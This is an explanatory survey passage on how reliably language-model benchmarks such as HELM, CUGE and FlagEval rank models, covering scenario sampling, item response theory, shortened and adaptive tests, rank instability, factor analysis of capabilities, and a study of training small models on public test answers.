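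The test for similarity depends on what the reader wants to learn from the benchmark. For readers who want the full ranking, the team compared the order of every pair of models. For those who want the best model, it checked how often the top two changed places. For those who want to know a model's general quality, it measured how far the model's mean win rate moved.

The choice of scenarios was unreliable for all three purposes. With a different set of 16 scenarios, HELM would probably have produced a different order, scores and winners. Dropping scenarios to save money, a common practice, therefore reduces reliability the most.

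The test is harsh because each random draw leaves out more than a third of the scenarios on average. It also assumes that other scenarios would have been just as valid, which the team concedes would be wrong for a suite whose tests covered exactly the known capabilities. CUGE's developers come closest to claiming such coverage, but they replaced most of their list of capabilities within six months.

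**Datasets within scenarios.** The choice of the 40 datasets also made the rankings unreliable, but counting each dataset separately reduced how often the top models changed places from 22% of draws to 14%. Datasets from the same scenario did not rank models more alike than datasets from different scenarios, so there was little reason to group them. The team recommends averaging over the individual datasets for the overall score and reporting the groups separately.

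**Prompts.** HELM ran each question with three sets of solved examples, so 3,000 runs cover only 1,000 questions. The IBM team found that using 3,000 questions, each with one randomly chosen set, gives more reliable results for the same number of runs. HELM could cut more than half of its computation without losing reliability. However, a test with one random set per question no longer shows how a particular set of examples affects the answers, as HELM's first results did for davinci.

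The choice of questions hardly affected the ranking. With a tenth of the questions, the ranking was nearly the same, and even with 400 times less computation the models fell into the same small groups. The choice of scenarios mattered more, because adding questions to the same scenarios measures performance on those scenarios more precisely but doesn't show how the models would perform on others.

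Models next to each other in the ranking often changed places even when the team used all of HELM's questions, so a lead of one place means little. For models two places apart, a quarter of the computation was enough to keep the error rate below 5%. The team concluded that discussing which model holds HELM's top place is "pointless".

### Flash-HELM

The IBM team turned these results into a cheaper procedure, Flash-HELM, which spends most of its effort on the best models. Stanford later added the method to HELM's software. Stanford CRFM's *Efficient-HELM*, a guide to using it, lists how precise a rank is for a given number of questions:

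| Questions per scenario | Uncertainty of the rank | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±5 places | 400 times |
| 20 | ±4 | 200 times |
| 50 | ±3 | 80 times |
| 200 | ±2 | 20 times |
| 1,000 | ±1 | 4 times |
| All | ±1 | None |

Flash-HELM starts with 20 questions per scenario and runs the whole test only on models near the top. If a model comes 30th, its true rank is probably no better than 26th, which places it safely among the weak models, so testing stops. A model that comes 15th might really be 11th, so it gets 50 questions per scenario.

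The team tested this on seven models that had not been part of its analysis. It ranked them within the intended precision using up to 200 times less computation. According to the guide, the figures in the table are conservative, and no error in the team's experiments exceeded two places. The guide supports only HELM's original leaderboard, now called HELM Classic.

Measuring weak models so roughly does little harm if the aim is to choose the best model. But Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that the lowest-ranked models also matter when the test is about safety.

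### Allowing for the difficulty of questions

Truong and colleagues also object to averaging over a random sample, because the average depends on how hard the sampled questions are. They use item response theory, a set of methods from school and psychological testing that estimates each question's difficulty together with each test-taker's ability.

Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every language model an ability θ and every question a difficulty z on the same scale. It uses a curve like Epoch AI's, but for single questions instead of whole benchmarks. The probability of a correct answer is

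P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

Two invented models show how it works:

| | Ability | Easy questions (difficulty −1) | Hard questions (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Model B | 1 | 88% | 50% |

Model B is better on both kinds of question. But suppose A answers only easy questions and B only hard ones, perhaps because two hospitals test them on patient data that they can't share. A plain average then puts A ahead, by 73% to 50%. Solving the formula for ability corrects this:

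θ = z + ln(P / (1 − P))

This gives −1 + ln(73/27), or about 0, for Model A and 1 + ln(50/50), or 1, for Model B.

Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Truong and colleagues estimated them from the right and wrong answers of 183 models to 78,712 questions in 22 HELM datasets. They chose the difficulties that made these answers most likely, so a question that only strong models got right received a high difficulty. This step, called calibration, is expensive because it requires answers from many models for each new question. The team therefore trained a program to predict difficulty from a question's text, and its predictions worked about as well.

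With calibrated questions, a new model can take an adaptive test. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and chooses the question that should add the most information. The standard measure is Fisher information, which for the Rasch model is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. If the model being tested has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the value is 0.25, almost three times the 0.09 for a question it has a 90% chance of answering correctly.

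Adaptive tests needed on average half as many questions as random selection to reach the same reliability, and in the best case 82% fewer. But these figures come from 200 simulated test-takers. Real language models are less predictable, for instance because some have seen a question in training. Truong and colleagues' summary for Stanford CRFM describes one trial with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the toxicity dataset CivilComments. Over the first 200 questions, the adaptive test came closer to the result for the whole dataset than random selection did.

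In another of the paper's tests, the team estimated a model's strength from 50 questions and then predicted which of 50 other questions it would get right. The Rasch model scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The plain average had to score 0.5, because it assigns the same probability to every question. The comparison therefore confirms that some questions are harder than others, but it doesn't show that averages rank models badly.

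If all language models answer the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as the average does, because its estimate of ability depends only on the number of correct answers. The Rasch model is useful when they answer different questions. In a better test of this, Truong and colleagues drew sets of 100 questions chosen to be easy or hard. The Rasch estimates stayed near the value for the full dataset, while the averages were often far from it.

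The Rasch model ignores guessing, although a very weak model can get about 25% on four-option questions by guessing. More complex versions add a guessing rate and let questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. They did not do better here, probably because 183 models are too few to estimate so many extra parameters. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites later simulations of the same problem, which arises whenever a suite has few models and many questions. Its own method uses the models' probabilities as well as their right and wrong answers.

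### Shorter tests in 2026

Ling, Lin and colleagues (*Are We Testing Too Much?*, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, most of them published since 2024. On some well-known tests, less than 20% of the questions gave nearly the same results as the whole set. But they found no share of questions that is generally safe to remove, and distinguishing models with similar scores may require almost the full test.

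The number of questions needed to tell two models apart depends on the gap between them. Suppose both get about 80% of questions right and their mistakes are unrelated. If the true gap is 10 points, about 120 questions are enough for a statistically significant difference. If it is two points, about 3,100 are needed. A shortened test that separates good models from bad ones may therefore be too short to rank the best two.

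Ling and colleagues also report that random selection often competes well with much more elaborate methods. Many of those methods use earlier models' answers to find the most informative questions, which works only if new models behave like old ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this assumption on seven datasets by selecting 10% of the questions using only weaker models, then evaluating the top 30% of models. Random selection beat nearly all the alternatives. When the earlier and later models were of similar strength, random selection did clearly worse, so the elaborate methods are better suited to comparing versions of a familiar model than to judging a much stronger new one.

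BestRand, the method in *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), looks for a random subset on which a few earlier models score about the same as on the full test. It did better than the learned methods with only five earlier models, and stayed close to the best of them when hundreds or thousands were available.

The largest savings in these studies come from safety tests. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried adaptive tests on six safety benchmarks. Where the short test could reproduce the full ranking with a correlation above 0.90, it cut costs by at least 80%, and by up to 99.9% on AIR-Bench 2024, a cut that would leave five questions in a 5,000-question benchmark.

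However, a correlation of 0.90 is a lenient standard. If ten models each swapped places with a neighbour, so that first became second, third became fourth and so on, the correlation would still be 0.94. A test could therefore meet the standard while ranking the wrong model first. Five questions would also reveal little about which kinds of dangerous request a model accepts, which is often the reason for running a safety test.

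Other work deals with limits of the basic method:

- The Rasch model needs answers that are simply right or wrong, which excludes summaries and translations. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to continuous scores and stops early when possible. Compared with adaptive tests of a fixed length, stopping early saved another 32% of the questions and 39% of the cost.
- Adaptive tests usually need calibrated questions, which a new benchmark doesn't have. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) avoids this by leaving the questions alone and deciding during the run when there is enough data.
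- *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) skips whole benchmarks and predicts the missing scores from the others, with an estimate of how far to trust each prediction. This differs from simply dropping scenarios, but it relies on old relations between benchmarks that a new kind of model may not follow.

### Diversity against stability

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) argues that adding more varied scenarios can make a benchmark's rankings less stable. The more the model rankings differ from task to task, the more easily a small change can alter the overall ranking.

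They treat a benchmark as an election in which tasks are the voters and models the candidates. This lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- No single voter decides every outcome.
- If all voters prefer A to B, A ranks above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two, not on other candidates.
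- The method works for every possible combination of votes.

Mean win rate fails the third condition, as the example with Models A, B and C shows. Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings, so it does not apply to averages of scores like those of GLUE and CUGE. It also doesn't show how often such failures occur, so Zhang and Hardt measured both properties in 18 existing benchmarks.

Their measure of diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look unrelated. To measure stability in benchmarks that use win rates, including three based on HELM, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models that would most change the top models' order. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one model moved by half the length of the table or more.

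For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing which model does better. If two models score 90% and 50% on yes-or-no questions, randomising half of the answers gives them 70% and 50%, so the first model's lead falls from 40 points to 20. If the second model leads by 30 points on another, unchanged task, it now has the higher average.

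| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

The correlation between diversity and the share of reordered pairs was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. The correlations between diversity and the largest change in rank were 0.77 and 0.50, respectively.

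Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions. No change of this kind can alter the overall ranking if every task ranks the models in the same order, but otherwise the result depends on how much each task counts. The changes are also the worst that Zhang and Hardt's program could find, and they can be extreme, randomising up to about 99% of a task's answers. In an average, this gives the task almost no weight. Zhang and Hardt call such changes "irrelevant", which makes their effect on the ranking sound more alarming than it is, because the most extreme ones come close to removing a test.

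Their measure of diversity also does not show why tasks disagree. The tasks may test different skills, or the models may be so similar that chance decides the order. The figures for the Open LLM Leaderboard cover only the top 100 of several thousand models, so chance may account for much of its high diversity score. Adding a task that tests a different skill, such as translation, may therefore cause less instability than the correlation implies, as long as the models differ clearly on it.

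Gordienko and colleagues challenge the theoretical basis, arguing that Arrow's fourth condition requires a method to handle any combination of rankings, while the rankings produced by real metrics follow patterns. They studied HELM's results for 23 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, this time treating metrics as the voters. Rankings based on average rank, equivalent to mean win rate, were unstable. On world history, adding a Llama-2 model that was less accurate than all 15 others moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

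Their alternative is majority voting, in which one model ranks above another if it does better on more metrics. Adding a third model cannot reverse the order of the first two, because each comparison uses only the two models' own results. However, majority voting can produce circular rankings. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three metrics of accuracy, speed and output length.

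Such circles were fairly rare. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy but 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Many cases involved only three to five models, and larger sets were less likely to have the patterns that guarantee a consistent order. For a leaderboard with dozens of models, it may be more realistic to use Gordienko and colleagues' fallback and publish a shortlist of models that beat all the others, letting users choose among them.

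### Training on the test questions

All these methods assume that the scores were obtained honestly. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, tested how easily a developer could cheat on HELM Lite, a ten-scenario version of HELM. They trained small models, with fewer than 250 million parameters, on the public test questions and answers.

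One was a version of BART, an older text model, with 69 million parameters. It trained on nine scenarios and never saw the tenth, OpenBookQA. The table shows seven of the ten results:

| Scenario | Best model on the leaderboard, May 2025 | Small BART trained on the test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| LegalBench (legal tasks) | 75.7 | 99.5 |
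| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6 | 98.0 |
| NaturalQuestions, closed-book | 50.2 | 99.8 |
| WMT 2014 (translation, BLEU) | 26.2 | 73.8 |
| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 97.2 | 0.0 |

The small model beat the leaderboard's best result on all nine scenarios it was trained on. When Hasan and colleagues trained the same kind of model on MMLU alone, it scored 89.7% on MMLU and under 3% on each of the other scenarios.

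A score of zero on OpenBookQA is worse than guessing, which would give 25%. The model had apparently not learned to return a valid answer to an unfamiliar question. Its failure therefore looks more dramatic than that of a larger model, which could at least choose an option.

Neither the mean win rate nor a plain average would have revealed the cheating. A model that comes first on nine scenarios and last on one has a mean win rate of 0.90. The small BART's plain average over all ten scenarios is 83.7, while an imaginary model with the leaderboard's best result on every scenario would average 76.7. A reader would have to look at the individual scores to notice the zero.

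Hasan and colleagues trained their models to memorise the answers, which shows that this is possible but not that developers have done it. A tiny model at the top of HELM would also have attracted suspicion at once. A more realistic danger is a large model whose trillions of words of training data include some of the test questions. Its inflated scores would be much harder to spot, because it would also do reasonably well on new questions. The study did not test such models.

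HELM publishes its questions, answers and code so that others can repeat and check its results, but this openness also makes this kind of training easy. Hasan and colleagues recommend adding private or regularly changing tests. These protect the answers better, but outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answer keys the way Li and colleagues checked a sample of CMMLU. Shortened tests increase the risk if the selection is fixed and public, because a developer then needs only a few hundred leaked or memorised answers instead of tens of thousands.

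## Do the named capabilities show up in the scores? Studies from 2023 to 2026

CUGE puts two datasets under reading comprehension and averages their scores. This makes sense only if both measure the same skill, and if that skill differs from those under the other headings. Researchers can check this by looking at how scores on different tests vary together across many models. Several teams have done so since 2023, mostly with English benchmarks, and have found fewer distinct capabilities than the suites list. In most of these studies, one general factor explains most of the differences between models, and the tests also form a few broad groups.

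### What factor analysis looks for

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, calculated how strongly the scores of 29 models on HELM's tests correlate. A correlation of 1 means that one score rises in exact proportion to the other, while 0 means that they have no linear relation. These are the results for six of the tests:

| | MATH | NaturalQuestions | BoolQ | ICE | TwitterAAE |
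|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MATH | | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| NaturalQuestions | | | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| BoolQ | | | | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| ICE | | | | | 0.92 |

GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, while NaturalQuestions and BoolQ contain questions about a passage. ICE and TwitterAAE measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, drawn from national varieties of English in ICE and from tweets in TwitterAAE. The two tests in each pair correlate at 0.92 or more, while no correlation between tests from different pairs exceeds 0.72. A suite with headings for mathematics, reading and text prediction would fit these results well. If all 15 correlations were around 0.9, the scores would give no reason to use three separate headings. If GSM8K correlated better with BoolQ than with MATH, a mathematics heading would be misleading.

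HELM's results include a case of this last kind. In CivilComments a model judges whether a comment is toxic, and in IMDB whether a film review is positive. Burnell and colleagues labelled both as tests of comprehension, but scores on the two correlate at only 0.17, while CivilComments correlates with GSM8K at 0.89. An average of the two classification tests would combine scores that are only weakly related.

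Factor analysis looks for such patterns in all the tests at once. It assumes that a few hidden quantities, called factors, lie behind the scores:

score on a test = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + error

Each model has its own value for each factor, and each test has loadings that show how much it depends on each factor. If there were only one factor, the correlation between two tests would be the product of their loadings. GSM8K and MATH would then need loadings of about 0.98 each to produce their correlation of 0.96, and ICE and TwitterAAE would need about 0.96 each. GSM8K and ICE should therefore correlate at 0.98 × 0.96, or 0.94, but they correlate at 0.30, so one factor can't explain the table.

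In an exploratory analysis, the computer estimates all the loadings and the researcher names the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which tests belong to which factor and checks how well that arrangement fits. Confirmatory analysis is closer to what the designers of a layered suite would need, and *AI Cartography* (2026) uses it to compare six possible structures for a collection of benchmark questions. But neither method can check a heading with only one dataset under it, such as mathematics or conversation in CUGE.

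### Three factors in HELM's results

Burnell and colleagues used 27 of HELM's 34 tests, leaving out those with many missing results or no clear cognitive basis. Their exploratory analysis produced three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance in the scores, or 82% in total (the three figures add up to 81% because of rounding).

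A second analysis, with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples, also found three factors and assigned each test to at most one of them. The table compares this with HELM's own headings:

| HELM heading | Reasoning | Comprehension | Language modelling | No factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| Reasoning | 5 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Language modelling | – | – | 4 | – |
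| Summarisation | – | 2 | – | – |
| Text classification | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Knowledge | – | 1 | – | – |
| Bias | 1 | – | – | – |

The language-modelling tests all grouped together, but the tests under the reasoning heading were split. The task of closing brackets in the right order and a set of simple logic puzzles grouped with the comprehension tests, and a test based on law-school entrance exams fit into no group. BBQ's questions about stereotypes grouped with the mathematics problems, which Burnell and colleagues suggest is because a model has to reason to avoid the stereotyped answer.

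BBQ may load on the reasoning factor even if it doesn't require reasoning. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 3.58 on the factor and text-davinci-002 scored 3.11. Anthropic's model came third with 1.04, and the other 26 scored between −0.60 and 0.61. The factor therefore mostly separates two versions of one model from the rest, and any test on which those two did unusually well would load on it. In HELM's first results, text-davinci-002 was far ahead of every other model on BBQ.

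The three-factor solution also fits the data poorly. Its comparative fit index, which compares the solution with one that assumes no correlations, was 0.70, and social scientists usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit because they had only 29 models. They call the interpretation of the factors somewhat subjective and suggest that HELM may lack tests of other abilities, such as creative writing.

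### Studies with one dominant factor

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to predict how well future models would do. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, they applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that differ mainly in size. Principal component analysis is related to factor analysis but has no error terms. It finds the weighted average of the tests that captures the most variance, then does the same with what is left. The first component, a general average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third programming alone. Together, the three captured about 97%.

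Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, came closer to testing a list of capabilities. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they grouped leaderboard tests under headings from a theory of human intelligence, including quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). They could not get this grouping to fit the scores, but they could fit a general factor for all the tests plus a factor that combined reading and writing with subject knowledge.

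Two studies from 2026 also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used scores from Artificial Analysis, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* used published scores for major releases.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
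| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

For comparison, Krakauer gives 40% to 60% as typical of human intelligence tests.

### How both results can hold

The six HELM tests in the first table form three distinct pairs, but all 15 correlations between the tests are positive and average 0.60. A single component, roughly the average of the six tests, would therefore explain at least (1 + 5 × 0.60) / 6, or 67%, of the variance. Across all 27 tests, the average correlation is 0.56, so a single component would explain at least 58%. Applying Ruan and colleagues' method to Burnell and colleagues' data would therefore also have produced a dominant component.

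Burnell and colleagues instead used rotation, which lines each factor up with a cluster of tests and divides the general part among the factors. The factors can then correlate. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. Psychologists describe human abilities in much the same way, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom.

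The results also depend on which models and tests are included. In HELM, instruction tuning correlated positively with reasoning scores (0.44) but negatively with language-modelling scores (−0.50). Ruan and colleagues' main analysis could not have shown this contrast, because it left out instruction-tuned models and had no test of text prediction. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the conflicting results suggest that the available tests are not yet varied enough for this kind of analysis.

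Whether one factor dominates can depend on how the scores are analysed. *Quantifying construct validity* examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult puzzles. A standard analysis found one factor that explained 72% of the shared variance across tasks. A second analysis, which accounted for model size and for the S-shaped rise in scores from guessing level towards 100%, found three main factors that explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

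The thesis concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size, but its own results don't quite support this. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so most of the change came from the curve. The three factors also start to rise at different model sizes, beginning with tasks such as counting objects and ending with keeping track of objects that people swap, so they may partly sort the tasks by difficulty.

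### Few models, close relatives and shared data

Scores on different tests correlate partly because newer and larger language models tend to do better on all of them, just as height correlates with vocabulary in children aged four to twelve because both increase with age. In Krakauer's data, release date alone explains between 47% and 72% of the variance on each test. When Krakauer removed this trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The general factor therefore reflects progress over time in part, but not entirely.

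Many of the models are also closely related, so they don't each count as independent evidence. OpenAI and Cohere supplied 17 of Burnell and colleagues' 29 models, and the 4,395 models in the thesis share 64 architectures. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, largely to remove near-duplicates. The strengths of a model family can even look like a capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* removes the general dimension from its benchmark data and names the main remaining one after Anthropic's Claude models.

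Shared training data is harder to allow for. Most developers train on overlapping collections of web text, and they know which benchmarks their customers will look at. If a developer adds many exam questions to the training data, scores in law, medicine and chemistry may rise together. The scores would then correlate because of the developer's choice of data, even if the three subjects required different skills.

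The pattern also changes as developers change their methods. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. This might mean models are becoming more specialised, but the later figure comes from four models, and Krakauer says the data cannot confirm a second factor.

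Krakauer also removed the general component to see which tests were still correlated. GSM8K's school mathematics paired with programming, while MATH's competition problems paired with graduate-level science. This would count against a single mathematics heading, but the method exaggerates such splits. Subtracting roughly the average of five tests forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, regardless of the models' abilities, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24.

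### Capability headings in newer results

The most direct comparison for a layered suite comes from Epoch AI, which sorts benchmarks into categories. The median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79 if they are from the same category and 0.68 if they are from different ones. The categories group similar tests, but they make only a small difference to how strongly benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI uses these correlations to justify its general index, which now combines 41 benchmarks. It also warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations between benchmarks that cover a long period.

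The evidence that "safety" is a single capability is weaker. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. The largest cluster of benchmarks measured how strictly a model refuses requests. Three of them reward refusal, but stricter models score worse on the fourth, OR-Bench-Hard. If a suite averaged all four under "safety", a very strict model and a very lenient one could get the same score.

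TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, falls under different factors depending on which other tests are analysed with it. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, it grouped with reasoning tests. In the analysis of safety benchmarks, it formed a factor with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), it dominates a factor that the researchers call "misconception resistance". A factor that rests mainly on one dataset could just as well reflect that dataset's format or wording as a capability.

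*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks, across 56 benchmarks, whether tests of similar concepts correlate and whether tests of different concepts can be told apart. The researchers released their model scores, so someone with a new benchmark can repeat both checks by running only a few of the same models on it. They warn that the second check does not account for a general factor, which could make tests of different concepts look alike.

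### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid factor analysis, because its results change with every new group of models. They start from the questions instead. For each question, they rate how much it demands on 18 scales, from 0 (nothing) to 5 or more:

- eleven scales for cognitive skills, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds
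- five for knowledge, divided into applied, natural, social and formal sciences and everyday knowledge
- two for other sources of difficulty: how unusual the question is, and how much time it takes

A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. A question with four options gets 75%.

Written instructions define each level and give three example questions for it. GPT-4o applied them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with that consensus.

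To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group questions by their level on that scale, leaving out any that demand more on another scale. They then fit a curve to the share of correct answers at each level and define the model's ability as the level at which it would get half the questions right. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences. The curve resembles the one in item response theory, but the difficulties come from the written scales rather than other models' answers, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of older ones.

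A question can count towards several abilities if its highest rating is shared. Suppose that three questions have these invented ratings:

| Question | Comprehension | Arithmetic | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much change does the customer get? | 2 | 2 | Both |
| Which clause of a long contract applies? | 4 | 1 | Comprehension |
| What is the total of 40 large amounts? | 1 | 4 | Arithmetic |

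A model that can't calculate and a model that misreads numbers may both fail the first question, and labelling it with both skills would not tell them apart. The other two questions can separate them, because each relies heavily on only one skill. The scales help researchers choose such questions, but they don't show why a model failed a particular question.

The ratings also showed that some benchmarks match their labels poorly. A Chinese civil-service exam that is supposed to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly all the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time have questions of almost the same difficulty, so they can't show at what level a model begins to fail.

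Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program for each of 15 models to predict from the 19 numbers which questions the model would get right. They measured how often the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, where guessing scores 0.5. The weighted average was 0.84 for questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A Llama model trained on the full text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks.

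These predictions are useful, but they are weaker evidence that the 18 abilities are separate. Six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set. Some scales also overlap heavily. For example, the conceptualisation and abstraction scale correlates above 0.8 with two others. The ratings may also partly reflect which questions are hard for GPT-4o, since GPT-4o rated the questions and its successes were the easiest to predict (0.88), though only slightly easier than those of Llama-3.1-405B (0.87).

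*Scales++* (2025) uses the ratings differently, to choose a smaller set of questions so that tests are cheaper to run. *Quantifying construct validity* questions whether to start from human categories at all, because language models get better at nearly everything as they are made larger, which has no parallel in people.

### What benchmark developers say they measure

A suite that collects existing datasets also inherits their capability labels. Bean and colleagues examined how well developers justify these labels. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine reviewers then accepted 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

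| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were for concepts that researchers define in different ways or have not clearly defined, such as harmlessness. This leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. The 53.4% is also generous, because it includes developers who only argued that their design reflects what users want. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

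In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the developers described what they were measuring as a combination of several parts. Bean and colleagues recommend testing each part separately. Their example is GSM8K, which requires reading, logical reasoning and arithmetic. They suggest rating how much of each skill a problem requires, as Zhou and colleagues do. They accept that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is good enough.

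### The case for lists made by hand

A school report lists mathematics and history separately, although pupils who do well in one tend to do well in the other. The separate marks are still useful, because a university engineering department needs the mathematics mark and a pupil needs to know what to work on. CUGE's list of capabilities, which its developers based partly on a school syllabus, can be useful in the same way even if it doesn't describe how a language model works inside.

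The correlations still allow for many such differences. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. At that level, knowing a model's score on one benchmark narrows the likely range of its score on the other by only about a quarter. The average pattern among hundreds of models may therefore not hold for the three that someone is choosing between. In HELM's results, for instance, BLOOM was among the best models at predicting text but only average at comprehension and reasoning.

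Prediction offers another way to test whether a distinction is worth making. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applies structural and predictive tests to benchmarks based on economically useful work, using 421 model configurations (models with particular settings). The structural tests look at how scores group together, while the predictive tests compare several factors with one general index as predictors of a benchmark's scores. The two kinds of test disagree about these benchmarks, so factor analysis alone cannot decide whether they deserve their own heading.

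Imperfect correlations are also a reason not to average all the scores under a heading. Even within a category, a correlation of 0.79 means that one score narrows the likely range of another by only about 39%. For a reader who needs a model for medical questions, the medical dataset is a better guide than the "knowledge" average. A heading such as "customer service" also needs evidence that models scoring well under it serve customers well, which factor analysis cannot provide.

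## HELM splits into separate leaderboards and FlagEval widens, 2023 to 2026

HELM's developers gave up its single large grid about a year after introducing it. From December 2023 they published smaller leaderboards for general capabilities, safety, images, long texts and individual languages. Several of these ranked models by mean score instead of mean win rate. BAAI kept FlagEval's three axes and added images, video, debates and an arena. In 2026 Stanford stopped adding results to HELM's leaderboards, and the Eclipse Foundation, a European open-source organisation, began to adapt FlagEval for Europe.

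### HELM Lite: what Stanford cut first

Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite*, call the original HELM comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". HELM Lite tests only general capabilities and ranks models on one accuracy metric per scenario. The team gave a reason for each cut:

| What HELM Lite dropped | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Two of the three sets of solved examples | The overall results should "hopefully" stay stable |
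| Altered questions for robustness and fairness | Both metrics correlated well with accuracy |
| Calibration | Many newer models no longer supplied probabilities |
| Predicting ordinary text | Same reason, plus technical trouble with long documents |
| Web search | Very expensive to run |

The correlation of robustness and fairness with accuracy is a weaker reason for dropping them than it appears, because HELM's scoring rule guarantees part of that correlation and the first run had notable exceptions. Calibration was a bigger loss, because accuracy did not reliably predict it. But the team had little choice about calibration, since nobody can measure it if the developer keeps the model's probabilities private.

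The savings made room for new fields in HELM Lite, which has ten scenarios. Seven come from the original HELM: story questions (NarrativeQA), Google queries answered with and without a passage, elementary science, MMLU and two sets of mathematics problems. The other three are MedQA (questions from US medical licensing exams), LegalBench (legal interpretation) and WMT 2014 (translation into English from five languages).

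Some of these scenarios use only a small part of the benchmark they are named after. HELM Lite uses five of LegalBench's 162 tasks and five of MMLU's 57 subjects, namely abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. The MMLU score on this leaderboard therefore does not measure a model's knowledge of history or medicine.

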